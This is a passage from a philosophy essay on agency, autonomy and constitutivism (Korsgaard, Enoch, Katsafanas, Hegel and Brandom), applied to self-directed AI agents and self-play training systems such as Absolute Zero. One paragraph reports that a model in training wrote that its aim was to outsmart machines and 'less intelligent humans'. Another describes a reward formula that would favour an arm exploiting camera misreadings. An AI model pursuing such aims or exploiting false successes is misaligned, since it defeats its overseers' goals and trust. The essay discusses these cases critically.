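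His suggestion implies that a machine needs more than goals and plans. Telling the example agent that it ought to lift a block would be pointless, because it has no view about whether there is reason to build towers. A system that judged some of its goals worth pursuing could recognise that it was falling short, even if coherence had no authority of its own.

Bratman answers Kolodny by arguing that coherence between means and ends is part of governing oneself, and that we have a reason to govern ourselves. If he is right, an agent that draws goals and drifts away from them fails to govern itself, even though it chose every goal. His answer still relies on self-governance being worth having, and it would apply to a machine only if the machine also had a reason to want self-governance.

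### Wright and Sparks on AI agents

Wright and Sparks applied this dispute to the design of AI in 2023. They start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of the "standard model", in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Russell compares the danger to the story of King Midas, whose wish came true exactly as he had stated it. He proposes machines that try to learn people's objectives but always remain uncertain about them, which gives the machines an incentive to ask before acting.

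In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks argue that this is an improvement but doesn't go far enough, since people sometimes want things that aren't good. They distinguish instrumental reason, which finds efficient means to given ends, from substantive reason, which also considers what the ends should be. They want machines that respond to normative reasons for adopting ends, and they say that a machine that pursues pointless ends in very sophisticated ways isn't really intelligent. This stretches the word "intelligent", since we would apply it to a brilliant forger, but the distinction between the two kinds of reason doesn't depend on that claim.

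By their standard, an autotelic agent may choose all its own goals and still reason only instrumentally. The example agent's sampler ranks goals by learning progress but does not evaluate whether learning progress is worth having. Wright and Sparks explicitly do not ask for Kantian autonomy, and say that machines may never be capable of the freedom it requires.

Wright (2023) gives a reason for this restraint in *Humanity Compatible*. Wright says that machines can't freely choose which incentive to act on, and always follow the one that best satisfies their performance measures in the ways their programming lays down. Wright contrasts them with a patient who refuses treatment out of fear, although he knows he ought to have it. A machine that assumed he was maximising his preferences might conclude that he "really" wanted the treatment, and push him into it.

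Wright's description of machines is too simple for systems that learn. A trained policy often fails to do what would score best on its measure, as when the arm nudges blocks it could lift. But the patient, unlike the arm, judges his refusal to be wrong while he is refusing.

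## Korsgaard from 1996 to 2009: practical identity and the unity of the agent

Korsgaard builds her theory of agency on people's ability to notice their motives and judge them. A patient who refuses treatment out of fear, and thinks he is wrong to refuse, is using this ability. Korsgaard's 1997 argument about means and ends left open where norms for ends come from, but she had already traced them to the ways people value themselves in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she went further and argued that people become agents only by following principles.

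### Reflection and practical identity

Korsgaard thinks an animal attends to the world and not to its own mind. A hungry dog sees meat and goes for it. A hungry woman can notice that she wants the meat, and this gives her some distance from the desire. She now has to ask whether the desire is a reason to eat. If she endorses it on reflection, she treats it as a reason.

Critics including Ebels-Duggan, discussed in Pendlebury (2025), object that this picture makes desires look like brute impulses, foreign to a person's rational mind. A woman may want to visit her mother in hospital because she sees that her mother is lonely, so her desire already comes with a reason. But Korsgaard's argument requires only that the woman can question the desire, whatever it contains.

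To endorse a desire, a person needs a standard. Korsgaard denies that anyone can simply see authority in a desire or its object, and a law from outside wouldn't help, because a person could ask why obey it. Her solution is Kant's categorical imperative, which requires only that a free will choose a maxim it can will as a law. Unlike Kant, she separates this from the moral law, which permits only maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. A man whose law is to do whatever he wants at the moment satisfies her categorical imperative but not the moral law.

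The law a person adopts depends on how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth undertaking. Most people have several. A woman may be a psychiatrist, a mother, a Catholic and a friend, and each identity gives her reasons to act. Her obligations come from what these identities forbid. Being a psychiatrist, for example, is enough to oblige her not to gossip about her patients. Korsgaard says that violating the identities that matter most to us is, for practical purposes, being dead or worse than dead.

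That comparison is too strong. In *Self to Self*, Velleman (2020) distinguishes a person's self-image from her being the same person over time. Someone in an identity crisis may say she no longer knows who she is, but she is still the same person. Korsgaard's practical identities are part of the self-image, and people do survive losing a vocation or a faith and find another.

### From particular identities to humanity

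The psychiatrist could give up her profession, and perhaps her religion. Korsgaard argues that she couldn't give up every such identity, because then she would have no reasons, and a reflective being can't act without reasons. Her need for some practical identity comes from being human, not from being a psychiatrist or a Catholic. Korsgaard understands a human being as an animal that must have a conception of itself in order to act. Once the psychiatrist sees this, she can ask whether it matters that such animals live up to their identities. Korsgaard thinks she has to say yes, because otherwise none of her particular identities could give her a reason. Valuing anything therefore commits her to valuing her own humanity.

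A critic may object that needing something doesn't make the need valuable. A smoker, for example, may need cigarettes to get through the day and wish he didn't. Korsgaard could reply that the smoker can wish this only because other things matter to him, whereas someone who rejected the need for reasons would have no reason left to reject it. That seems right, but it may show only that we can't help treating our humanity as valuable.

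The argument also has to show that I must value other people's humanity. Korsgaard concedes that consistency isn't enough, since I could value my own humanity, admit that you value yours, and conclude that we are at war. She answers that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. When a student asks a lecturer for a meeting and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, she thinks they are reasoning together towards one decision, not announcing the results of two private calculations. This description is natural, but two people who cared only about fitting the meeting into their own schedules could have the same conversation.

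### How a whole person acts

*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a critical notice of Korsgaard's 2009 book, illustrates its central idea with a demand that Iran stop developing nuclear technology. When Canada's foreign minister makes the demand, Canada has made it, because the country's constitution gives the minister that office. A Canadian pundit who makes the same demand speaks only for himself. Korsgaard thinks a person's actions need a similar explanation. If a desire bypasses a man's reason and moves his arm directly, something has happened in him, but he hasn't acted.

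In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, Korsgaard (2008) contrasts two models of the soul. On the Combat Model, which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are forces that compete for control. On the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs. Inclination proposes an action, such as going for a swim for pleasure, and reason decides whether to do it. To decide, the person asks whether she could will the maxim of swimming for pleasure as a universal law. The action is her own because it comes from her constitution, and so from her as a whole.

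Korsgaard denies that a person is identical to her reason, and draws on Kant's political theory to explain why. Kant calls a government despotic when the sovereign rules directly, even if the sovereign is the majority. In a republic, magistrates hold separate offices under a constitution, and the law depends on no particular person. By analogy, reason that merely suppressed the appetites would be a despot. A person follows reason because she identifies with her constitution, which gives reason the job of deciding.

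### Willing for this case only

Korsgaard still has to explain why the decision must follow a universal law. She tries to show that nobody could will something for this one case, with no implications for any other:

1. A person who chooses between two desires regards the choice as her own doing, and not as a battle she is watching.
2. To regard it that way, she must identify with the principle on which she chooses. Otherwise the principle is just a third force that happened to tip the balance.
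3. A principle applies to every relevantly similar case.
4. Someone who willed for this case only would have no such principle, so he could identify only with the desire he was acting on.
5. With each new desire he would be something else, and altogether only "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
6. A heap of impulses is not an agent, so nobody would have willed anything.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a principle may have exceptions nobody has thought of yet, as long as the person will revise it when those exceptions arise. Korsgaard calls such principles provisionally universal. A principle needn't be admirable either, since "I will do whatever I feel like" covers every case.

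The critical notice responds with an example from Frankfurt. A mother has concluded that she ought to give her child up for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers, she can't do it, and she sides with her wish to keep him. She need not want other mothers to do the same, or want to do it herself with a future child, yet it is hard to believe that she hasn't acted. The notice also questions the second step. A person can step back from a principle just as she can from a desire, and see it as one more force at work in her. Korsgaard answers such a regress by saying that some principles are constitutive of action, but this argument was supposed to establish that.

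Korsgaard's argument is more persuasive if it claims only that there can be no chooser unless something outlasts the single choice. A mother's love for her child can outlast a single choice, though it is not a universal principle.

### Who chose the tower?

The example agent draws a new goal every episode. It may stack blocks in one episode and tug at the glued block in the next, and it never treats an unfinished tower from an earlier episode as something to complete. Taken by themselves, its goals are a heap with no unity. But its success rates, policy and sampling formula persist across episodes. The formula, which applies to every kind of goal in every episode, is the closest thing the agent has to a principle of choice.

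However, Korsgaard requires the chooser to identify with the principle, and nothing in the program does more than follow the formula. A kitchen rota also lasts from week to week and settles who washes up, but it doesn't choose anyone. Treating the whole system as the agent, as a state is more than any of its officials, doesn't solve the problem. The sampler proposes goals and the policy carries them out, but no part can reject a goal as a parliament can reject a petition.

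The engineers could add a memory of every goal the agent has drawn and what came of it. Velleman thinks a person has access to her past selves through memories that represent the past from the point of view of whoever stored them. The arm's stored camera images also have a point of view, so they might supply something similar. The agent could then report that it was stacking on Monday, but recording a heap of impulses doesn't unify them. The agent could also remember a decision without being bound by it.

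Standing commitments would add more. Suppose the agent decides at nine o'clock to have a three-block tower by noon, and at ten the sampler draws pushing. To make sure the tower gets built, the engineers could lock the sampler until noon. But a lock works like the contract in a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will one day inherit land and means to give it to the peasants. He expects to grow conservative, so he signs a contract to give the land away that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself, because he treats his later reasons merely as obstacles. On her account, the agent at ten o'clock would have to treat its nine o'clock decision as a reason. It could drop the tower because the gripper had cracked, but not just because the sampler had drawn something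 else.

To act on such a commitment, the agent must also be able to reject a sampled goal. A component that tested each goal against the agent's earlier commitments would sort codes, as a filter on learning progress does, but by a standard the agent had helped to set. With all three additions, it would be fairly natural to say that the agent, and not just its sampler, had settled on the tower.

Korsgaard would still want the agent to be able to question the standard. Suppose it checked every goal against its commitments but could never ask whether those commitments, or the way it formed them, were any good. That inability would be a greater difficulty than the fact that engineers wrote the standard, since people don't invent most of their identities either.

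### Acting on instinct

Animals can't do this either, but Korsgaard still thinks they act. A cat's instincts are the laws of its own nature, so when it stalks a bird, the movement belongs to the whole cat. The cat doesn't choose or question its instincts. In *Reflections on the evolution of morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argues that biologists who look for the origins of morality in animal cooperation pay too little attention to "normative self-government".

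Korsgaard's account of animals comes largely from Aristotle. A living thing has a form that serves to keep it what it is, and an animal maintains itself partly through sensation. It perceives a threat to itself, such as lack of food, and revolts against it. She describes pain as the perception of a reason, although the animal doesn't know that it has one.

The sampling formula does nothing to keep the arm working, although it looks a little like an instinct in that it steers the arm in every episode and the agent never evaluates it. When the gripper wears, the success rate falls. The formula also counts a falling success rate as learning progress, so the agent pushes more often and wears the gripper further. A dog with a sore paw keeps its weight off the paw, so on Korsgaard's account the example agent falls short of an animal as well as of a person.

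The factory robot of Luck and d'Inverno comes closer to being like an animal, since it recharges when its power is low and pauses before it overheats. But its owners want it to keep running so that it can fit tyres, whereas a dog's heart and lungs serve the dog. Engineers could build a machine whose parts worked mainly to preserve it, but Korsgaard also takes animals to be conscious. Adding commitments and a power of rejection to the example agent would give it part of a person's structure without an animal's, and Korsgaard thinks our human identity depends on our animal one.

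### Cohen's Mafioso

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Korsgaard in the same 1996 volume. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous that he would rather not do, the Mafioso steels himself and does it because he thinks he must. He reflects on his code and endorses it, and he would lose his sense of who he is if he broke it. So Korsgaard's theory seems to imply that he is obligated to do the hideous thing.

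Korsgaard accepted that, in a sense, the code binds him until he gives it up. But she said he has a deeper obligation to give it up, which he would discover if he kept reflecting until he saw that his reasons depend on the value of humanity. *Deep Reflection* defends her along these lines, arguing that Cohen, and later Velleman, overlooked how much immoral action results from inadequate reflection.

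This reply depends entirely on the argument for humanity. Some Mafiosi have surely never considered that argument, but one who had worked through it, and granted that he must value his own humanity, might still deny that this gives his victims any claim on him. He would have reflected enough, but rejected a step that many philosophers also reject.

Cohen also denied that obligation is always a reaction against a threatened loss of identity. As Downing explains, Cohen thought that something a man considers wrong may be typical of him, and so apparently part of who he is. Korsgaard can answer this objection more easily, because a practical identity is a description under which one values oneself. A habitual liar may recognise himself in his lies without valuing himself as a liar.

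### O'Shea on what morality leaves open

In *A Law of One's Own* (2013), O'Shea uses the paradox that Pinkard found in Kant against Korsgaard. He grants that she can explain why we must adopt some practical identity, but he thinks she can't tell us which ones to adopt.

Korsgaard could say that morality requires some identities, forbids others, and leaves the rest to us. O'Shea replies that this makes practical reason an unstable mixture of rigorism and voluntarism, because the moral law is extremely strict but almost any consistent choice is acceptable outside morality. He doesn't mind such freedom when someone is choosing a novel for a train journey. But people also ask whether their character and desires as a whole are what they should be, and they weigh political, social, aesthetic and intellectual considerations as well as moral ones. If only their own endorsement counts in those deliberations,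 their reasoning depends on whatever they happen to care about.

Korsgaard can point out that a practical identity comes with standards. Someone who thinks of herself as a potter has reason to throw away a cracked bowl, whether or not she feels like it. But these standards don't help her much in deciding whether to give up pottery to train as a nurse. Morality permits both, and each identity gives her reasons in its own favor. She may have excellent grounds for preferring one, but Korsgaard's theory doesn't supply them. If she simply chooses the life she is drawn to, her choice is less like legislation than Korsgaard's language suggests.

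The charge is especially awkward for Korsgaard because she criticises other philosophers for stopping the demand for reasons too soon. If she set a less ambitious standard, she could allow that reflection may reasonably end before it reaches anything unconditional.

### How anyone can act badly

If action requires following the categorical imperative, a person who violated it would apparently not have acted. We couldn't blame a clerk for stealing, because the clerk's movements wouldn't count as theft. Korsgaard replies that a bad action is still an action, just as a badly built house is still a house. It is defective because it unifies its agent less well than a good action does. She also says that a soul, like a city, may have the wrong law, and borrows Plato's examples of souls governed by honour, prudence, wantonness or obsession.

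Korsgaard's best-developed case is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam. Feeling restless, he goes for a walk, sees an enticing book in a shop window, and goes in to look for it. Before he finds the book, he meets a friend and agrees to have a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without drinking the beer, in too much pain to study. Korsgaard thinks his law, to follow each desire as it comes, makes him almost incapable of effective action.

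The critical notice replies that a sensible student with good reasons at every turn could have had the same evening. The book might be a rare present for his father, and the friend might be someone he hopes to go out with. Korsgaard also ranks the soul obsessed with one thing as less unified than Jeremy's, although the obsessive lets nothing distract him. The arm in the example sticks to each goal until the episode ends, so it would not have drifted as Jeremy did. If effective action were the measure of unity, the arm would count as more unified than Jeremy, even though Jeremy's actions, unlike the arm's, belong to somebody.

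Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, objects that wicked people often plan carefully and may be thoroughly unified. She also finds a conflict in Korsgaard's position. To justify morality, Korsgaard ties autonomy to the categorical imperative, but to explain bad action, she lets an autonomous person choose a different law. Korsgaard's distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law removes part of this conflict, since a law of honour can satisfy the categorical imperative while violating the moral law. Korsgaard must then show that only the moral law fully unifies an agent, which her argument from public reasons is supposed to do. But the notice describes a nobleman who thinks each nobleman should give his inheritance to his own serfs. His reason is private in Korsgaard's sense, yet it still commits him to judging his later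 self by the same standard.

Pauer-Studer's solution is to treat the categorical imperative as constitutive of the practice of morality, not of agency as such. A chess player who moves a pawn wrongly once is still playing chess, but someone who rejects the rules altogether has stopped. Similarly, a person who breaks a moral rule remains a moral agent, while one who rejected morality outright would eventually lose that standing, though he could still be an agent. This makes bad action much easier to understand, but it gives up Korsgaard's most ambitious claim, that acting at all commits us to morality. It also implies that a machine could have the unity that agency requires without Kant's autonomy.

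## Why be an agent? Enoch's objection of 2006 and Katsafanas's Nietzschean theory

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch argued that a description of what it takes to be an agent doesn't give anyone a reason to be one. Even if Korsgaard or Velleman has the description right and certain norms follow from it, Enoch thinks those norms bind only someone who has a reason to be an agent. He argued that agency is like chess in this respect. A chess player who rejects the rules altogether stops playing, but he has done nothing wrong unless he has promised somebody a game.

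### The shmagent

Constitutivism is attractive partly because it could end a regress of justification. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains that we can ask of any norm why we should follow it, and that we seem able to answer only by citing another norm. A norm that was part of agency would not need another norm to support it, because nobody could act without being subject to it.

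Enoch replied by imagining a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists think all agents have. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he can't act without trying to constitute himself as a unified agent, he answers that she may classify his movements as she likes. He is content to perform "shmactions", which are like actions but lack that aim, and he asks why he should perform actions instead.

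Silverstein illustrates the objection with a game of chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should get out. The rules give her a reason to make a move only if she has a reason to be playing. According to Enoch, the nature of agency likewise yields only conclusions of the form "if you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do this". He disputes neither his opponents' accounts of agency nor the norms they derive from them. But his objection threatens every constitutivist theory, because for any aim that supposedly makes someone an agent, we can imagine a shmagent without it.

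### Whether anyone can stand outside agency

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that the comparison with chess fails because agency has two features that chess lacks. First, agency includes every other enterprise, since playing chess, running a shop and serving on a jury are all ways of acting. Second, it includes the evaluation of those enterprises, a feature Ferrero calls closure. A chess player can put the game aside to consider whether to go on, but someone who considers whether to go on being an agent is still weighing reasons for action, which only agents do.

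So if the shmagent really wants a reason, he is already taking part in the practice he claims not to care about. If he is completely indifferent to it, he isn't asking for anything, and Ferrero compares him to a parrot that has learned to recite the words. People can stop being agents, for example by taking a sleeping pill or by suicide, but they are still agents while they decide whether to do so.

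Enoch had anticipated this kind of reply and suggested that the shmagent might be an alienated participant, who can't leave the game of agency but plays it under protest. Ferrero answers that we usually understand such participation as pretence, as when a man with a gun to his head makes the moves of chess without trying to win. But pretending is intentional, so anyone who pretends to be an agent is an agent.

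Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word. He can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make it a prison. Agents also sensibly ask whether to stop being agents, as when they wonder whether to take a nap or to throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. In his view, the norms of agency often favor stopping. This need not count against those norms, just as it need not discredit a chess player's good judgment when it leads her to resign. Silverstein agrees with Ferrero that agency has a special connection with practical reasoning, but thinks talk of inescapability obscures it.

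In 2011 Enoch replied that Ferrero had mistaken the shmagent for a real opponent. The shmagent represents a problem that agents have with their own commitments, so silencing him doesn't solve it. Enoch imagined a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing papers corrupts the intellect. She may be inconsistent, but her argument could still be sound, and others who write papers would have to answer it. He also denied that an aim gains authority because we can't get rid of it. If someone couldn't stop playing chess, it would not follow that she had any reason to checkmate her opponent.

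Ferrero has since explained that he meant only to show that nobody can raise the question from outside agency. Agents can still ask it from inside, and in 2009 he had already granted that agency might then fail to justify itself. His reply therefore removes one argument that constitutivism can't succeed, but it doesn't explain how an aim gives anyone a reason.

A later, simpler reply is that constitutivism never needed a reason to be an agent. A tomato is red because of how its surface reflects light, and explaining this doesn't require another red thing. Reasons might likewise arise from agency even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Such a reason wouldn't help constitutivists, because they would have to explain it either through the nature of agency, which is the task they started with, or through something else, which would mean giving up their theory. This seems the best reply because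 it doesn't depend on what a shmagent can coherently ask. But constitutivists still have to explain why the aim of agency gives people reasons when the aim of chess doesn't.

### An aim that engineers install

The example agent can't escape its sampling formula, since no part of it can set the formula aside. If being unable to do otherwise gave an aim authority, the arm would have good reason to practise stacking. But a technician could rewrite the formula, so for her the arm's aim is as optional as a game of chess. She needs a reason to give the arm that aim, which will probably concern her experiments.

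Ferrero could accept all of this. On his account, agency is inescapable for those who ask for reasons and give them, and the arm does neither. If engineers built a system that did both, they would have decided whether to make an agent, but they wouldn't have decided what agency requires. If Velleman is right that agents aim at understanding themselves, a system without that aim would not be an agent, whatever its builders called it. Parents also decide whether to have a child, but their choice doesn't let the child escape agency when she asks what to do.

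Because such systems could be built, Enoch's character is more than a thought experiment. Suppose engineers train two language-model agents, give only one of them a drive towards self-understanding, and find that both argue equally well about what they have reason to do. Ferrero could say that the system without the drive really is asking for reasons. It would then be an agent, and self-understanding would not be the constitutive aim of agency. He allows for this when he writes that a shmagent may simply be promoting a different conception of agency.

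He could also say that the second system is only a parrot. But Ferrero dismissed the parrot because he saw no reason to expect creatures indifferent to agency to resemble agents systematically. If one of them uttered the shmagent's speech, it would be a "bizarre coincidence". When a language model writes such a speech, it is not a coincidence, because engineers have trained the model on an enormous number of sentences by people asking for reasons and giving them. The resemblance still doesn't prove that the model is asking for anything.

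### Drives and resistance

Katsafanas (2011), in *Deriving ethics from action*, proposed a constitutive aim based on the work of Friedrich Nietzsche. He developed the theory in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), after examining Velleman's and Korsgaard's theories. As *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism* explains, he wants to justify normative claims that are universal and authoritative, which apply to all agents regardless of their preferences, goals or character. An aim present in every action would be a natural place to look for that justification.

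The book describes two such aims. One is to be active in what one does, which requires that one approve of one's action and would still approve after learning more about one's motives. A father who scolds his son may approve of doing so because he thinks he is teaching the boy manners. He falls short of this aim if he would stop approving once he realised that he was taking out a bad day at work on his son.

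The other aim is the will to power, which here means seeking out resistance and overcoming it while pursuing some other end. Despite the name, it need not involve ruling over anybody.

Katsafanas derives this aim from Nietzsche's idea of a drive, which he examines in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013). A drive is a lasting disposition towards a kind of activity, and it affects what strikes a person as worth doing. Curiosity and aggression are examples. The argument goes roughly like this:

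1. A drive has an aim, which is a kind of activity, and an object, which is whatever gives it an occasion for that activity.
2. Obtaining the object doesn't satisfy the drive for long, because the drive was towards the activity. It soon finds another object.
3. Engaging in the activity involves meeting obstacles and getting past them.
4. So someone moved by a drive aims at meeting and overcoming resistance.
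5. Drives move people in all their actions.
6. So every action has this aim, whatever else it aims at.
7. An aim sets a standard of success and gives the person who has it some reason to meet that standard.
8. So everyone has some reason to seek resistance and overcome it.

The first four steps fit a woman who does the crossword on her train to work. If she wanted only a completed grid, she could copy the solution from the back page. A puzzle that she could fill in as fast as she could write would disappoint her, and so would one in which she couldn't answer a single clue. When she finishes a puzzle, she looks for another.

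She couldn't seek resistance without wanting something else as well, since a clue resists her only because she wants to solve it. An engineer therefore couldn't add the will to power to the example agent's goals as a fourth kind, alongside pushing and stacking. The will to power concerns how someone pursues her goals, whoever chose them, and a locksmith can satisfy it on a job that her employer assigned. In this respect Katsafanas agrees with Korsgaard and Velleman, who also look for agency in something other than the choice of goals. Kant would still call Katsafanas's principle heteronomous, since it depends on people's drives.

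### Lying in a hammock and paying a fine

People often deliberately avoid effort, as when they take the lift, buy ready-made pastry or lie in a hammock. If every action aims at resistance, these people are failing at something they are trying to do, which is hard to believe.

Katsafanas can reply that other aims sometimes overrule the will to power. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, he considers people who play chess intending to lose. Saying that they are playing chess is true but incomplete, like saying that someone at a job interview is "talking", because it leaves out a further aim that modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. Likewise, the man in the hammock might have the will to power but also a wish for rest that overrules it.

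In chess, however, we know from the rules that the aim is checkmate even when a player is trying to lose. We have no comparable way to know that the man in the hammock wants resistance. If seeking resistance is evidence for the aim, and avoiding resistance is only evidence that another aim has overridden it, then nothing anybody does could count against the theory.

The third step is also open to doubt. Someone who sings in the bath does what he wanted to do without having to overcome anything. Even when an activity always involves something, people need not aim at it. Running wears out a runner's shoes, but she doesn't run in order to wear them out. Katsafanas could answer that obstacles are part of what makes a crossword a crossword, whereas worn shoes are only a side effect of running. That is a good answer for crosswords, climbing and argument, but not for singing in the bath.

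Other critics reject the fifth step. A woman who pays a parking fine wants to avoid a larger one and believes that paying will achieve this. Her desire and belief explain what she does, and adding a drive to the explanation only makes its psychology more controversial. If drives explain only some actions, then power is the aim of only some actions, not of all of them as Katsafanas wanted to show.

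*Normativity and the Will to Power* questions both whether actions have a constitutive aim of this kind and what would follow for norms if they did. The second doubt is close to Enoch's, and it applies to the seventh step. A compulsive gambler aims to win each time he plays a fruit machine, but this hardly seems to give him a reason to put in another coin. Katsafanas could say that it gives him a weak reason, which his debts easily outweigh. This is consistent, but if any aim yields a reason, then having a reason matters little. The standard also doesn't favour decency, since a safe-breaker who prefers difficult safes meets it better than one who prefers easy ones. Katsafanas doesn't claim to derive the whole of morality from it.

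### Programs that look for difficulty

Since at least 2019, engineers have built learning systems that set themselves tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. The program repeatedly altered existing courses by widening gaps, raising stumps or roughening the ground. It kept a new course only if a walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, and it favoured the most unusual of these courses. It also tried walkers from one course on others. Some walkers eventually mastered courses that the researchers could not teach a walker by training it on them directly.

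In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. A single model writes small programming tasks as the proposer and tries to do them as the solver. Depending on the task, the solver must work out a program's output for a given input, find an input that would make a program produce a given output, or write a program that fits example inputs and outputs. Software runs the code to check that each task is valid and to mark the answers. The system needs no tasks written by people, and can start from a single program that returns its input.

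To estimate how hard a task is, the system lets the solver attempt it several times, eight in the main experiments. If a proposed task is valid, its reward is

reward = 0, if the solve rate is 0 or 1

reward = 1 − solve rate, otherwise

| Successful attempts out of eight | Solve rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult tasks get the highest reward, but their formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver solves in only one of eight attempts. A solver with a one-in-eight chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight about 34 per cent of the time, which leaves the proposer with nothing, so the average reward for such a task is about 0.53. The average reward peaks at about 0.65, when the solver has roughly a one-in-four chance, and falls to about 0.50 when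 the chance is even, so the formula still favours hard tasks over moderate ones.

The version built on a 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 per cent on tests of coding and mathematics, 10.2 points more than before this training. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its type, although the earlier models had trained on thousands of problems chosen by people. The name "Absolute Zero" is slightly misleading, because the original model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. Training the proposer made little difference. When the researchers trained only the solver, in a test with a general-purpose model, the average score fell by 1.4 points.

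Later systems changed the reward. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, and rewards the challenger most when half of the solver's answers to a question match the solver's most common answer. It has no software to mark the answers, so it treats the most common one as correct. As the questions got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on the solver's most common answer by having the challenger take its questions and answers from documents that the solver can't see.

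### Rewarding difficulty and aiming at it

The reward in *Absolute Zero* resembles the will to power more closely than learning progress does. The proposer gets no reward for a task that offers the solver no resistance or for one that the solver never overcomes. The example agent's sampler would favour even an easy task as long as its success rate was changing.

If the designer replaced the sampler's measure with this formula, using the arm's recorded success rates, pushing would be worth 0.09, stacking 0.50 and moving the glued block 0.98. The arm would then prefer to tug at a block that never moves. To an onlooker this might look like seeking resistance, but the high value comes only from the camera's occasional misreadings. *Absolute Zero* is less vulnerable to false successes because it runs the code to check each answer. It can still reward luck, since a task with eight equally likely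 answers would give the proposer an average reward of about 0.53 even if the solver only guessed.

The reward also doesn't show what the trained model aims at. Engineers use it during training to adjust the model, and many different habits could earn it. A proposer might learn to estimate what the solver would find hard and choose its tasks on that basis. It might also simply learn to write long programs with many nested loops, which happen to be hard for the solver at that stage. Researchers could tell which it had learned by stopping the training, pairing the proposer with a much stronger solver and showing the proposer that solver's results. If the proposer then wrote harder tasks, this would be some evidence that it chose tasks for their difficulty. If it kept writing the same nested loops, it would have a habit it learned because those tasks were hard for the earlier solver, but it would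 not be aiming to make tasks hard.

A model's statements about its aims are not reliable evidence either. During training, a version of *Absolute Zero* built on a Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. Zhao and colleagues reported this as a safety concern, but the model was not rewarded for outsmarting anyone.

Even a proposer that reliably sought difficulty would differ from the woman with the crossword, who wants both a hard clue and its solution. As the solver in *Absolute Zero* succeeds more often, its reward rises and the proposer's falls, eventually to zero. The same model plays both roles, so perhaps it could be described as seeking resistance and overcoming it. But the two rewards favor different outcomes, and a puzzle-setter who hopes that people will barely manage her puzzles has a different aim from someone who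 wants to solve them.

The distinction between a reward and an aim is also a problem for Katsafanas's theory. Evolution may have favoured children who played at the edge of their abilities, because they grew up more capable. But it could have done this by making them enjoy climbing trees and chasing each other, without giving them any aim of overcoming resistance. An adult's love of crosswords might have a similar history, in which case she would be aiming only to solve the clues.

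## Autonomy as a status that others recognise, from Hegel to Brandom

Korsgaard, Velleman and Katsafanas disagree about what makes someone an agent, but all three look for it within the individual. Johann Gottlieb Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, who took up Kant's philosophy in the decades after the *Groundwork*, thought that nobody could become a self-governing agent alone. Since the 1990s, Robert Pippin, Terry Pinkard and Robert Brandom have used this idea to explain how a person can give herself a law without being able to drop it at will.

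### The summons and the chess player

In the 1790s Fichte argued that a person first becomes aware of being free only through a "summons", another person's call to act. For example, a father asks his small daughter whether she will carry the bread to the table. He doesn't force her, and whether she carries it or refuses, she discovers that she had something to decide. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, points out that this goes well beyond Korsgaard's view that a call from another person can give me a reason, because Fichte thinks the call makes me an agent in the first place.

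Hegel added that recognition must be mutual. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he describes a master whose slave honours him, but the honour is worth little to the master because he doesn't respect the slave's judgment. To recognise someone in this sense is to treat him as able to make commitments and answer for them.

Brandom (1999) uses chess as an example in *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*. It is up to me whom I regard as a good chess player. If I count everyone who knows the moves, I easily qualify, but if I count only grandmasters, I can't just declare that I qualify, because it is not up to me whether grandmasters think I play well. Being a good player in this sense is a normative status, like being committed or entitled, and Brandom thinks all such statuses are social.

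### What I decide and what others decide

Pinkard found a difficulty in Kant's account of autonomy. If I alone make a law binding on myself, it seems I can also unmake it. His solution, taken from Hegel, is that somebody else must recognise the law as binding on us both. Neither of us starts from nothing, since we both grew up with a community's ways of giving reasons. Pippin, in *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008), likewise treats free agency as a status that people achieve together through their institutions. For example, a man who says he meant a remark kindly can't settle by himself whether he insulted anyone.

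In *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition* (2015), a draft chapter of his book *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), Brandom contrasts this with older accounts of obligation. In the oldest, a superior commands and a subordinate has to obey. Leibniz saw that this explanation is circular if the superior needs a right to command and only a command can create rights. Rousseau and Kant removed the inequality by having one person both command and obey. Hegel kept two people but gave each of them both roles.

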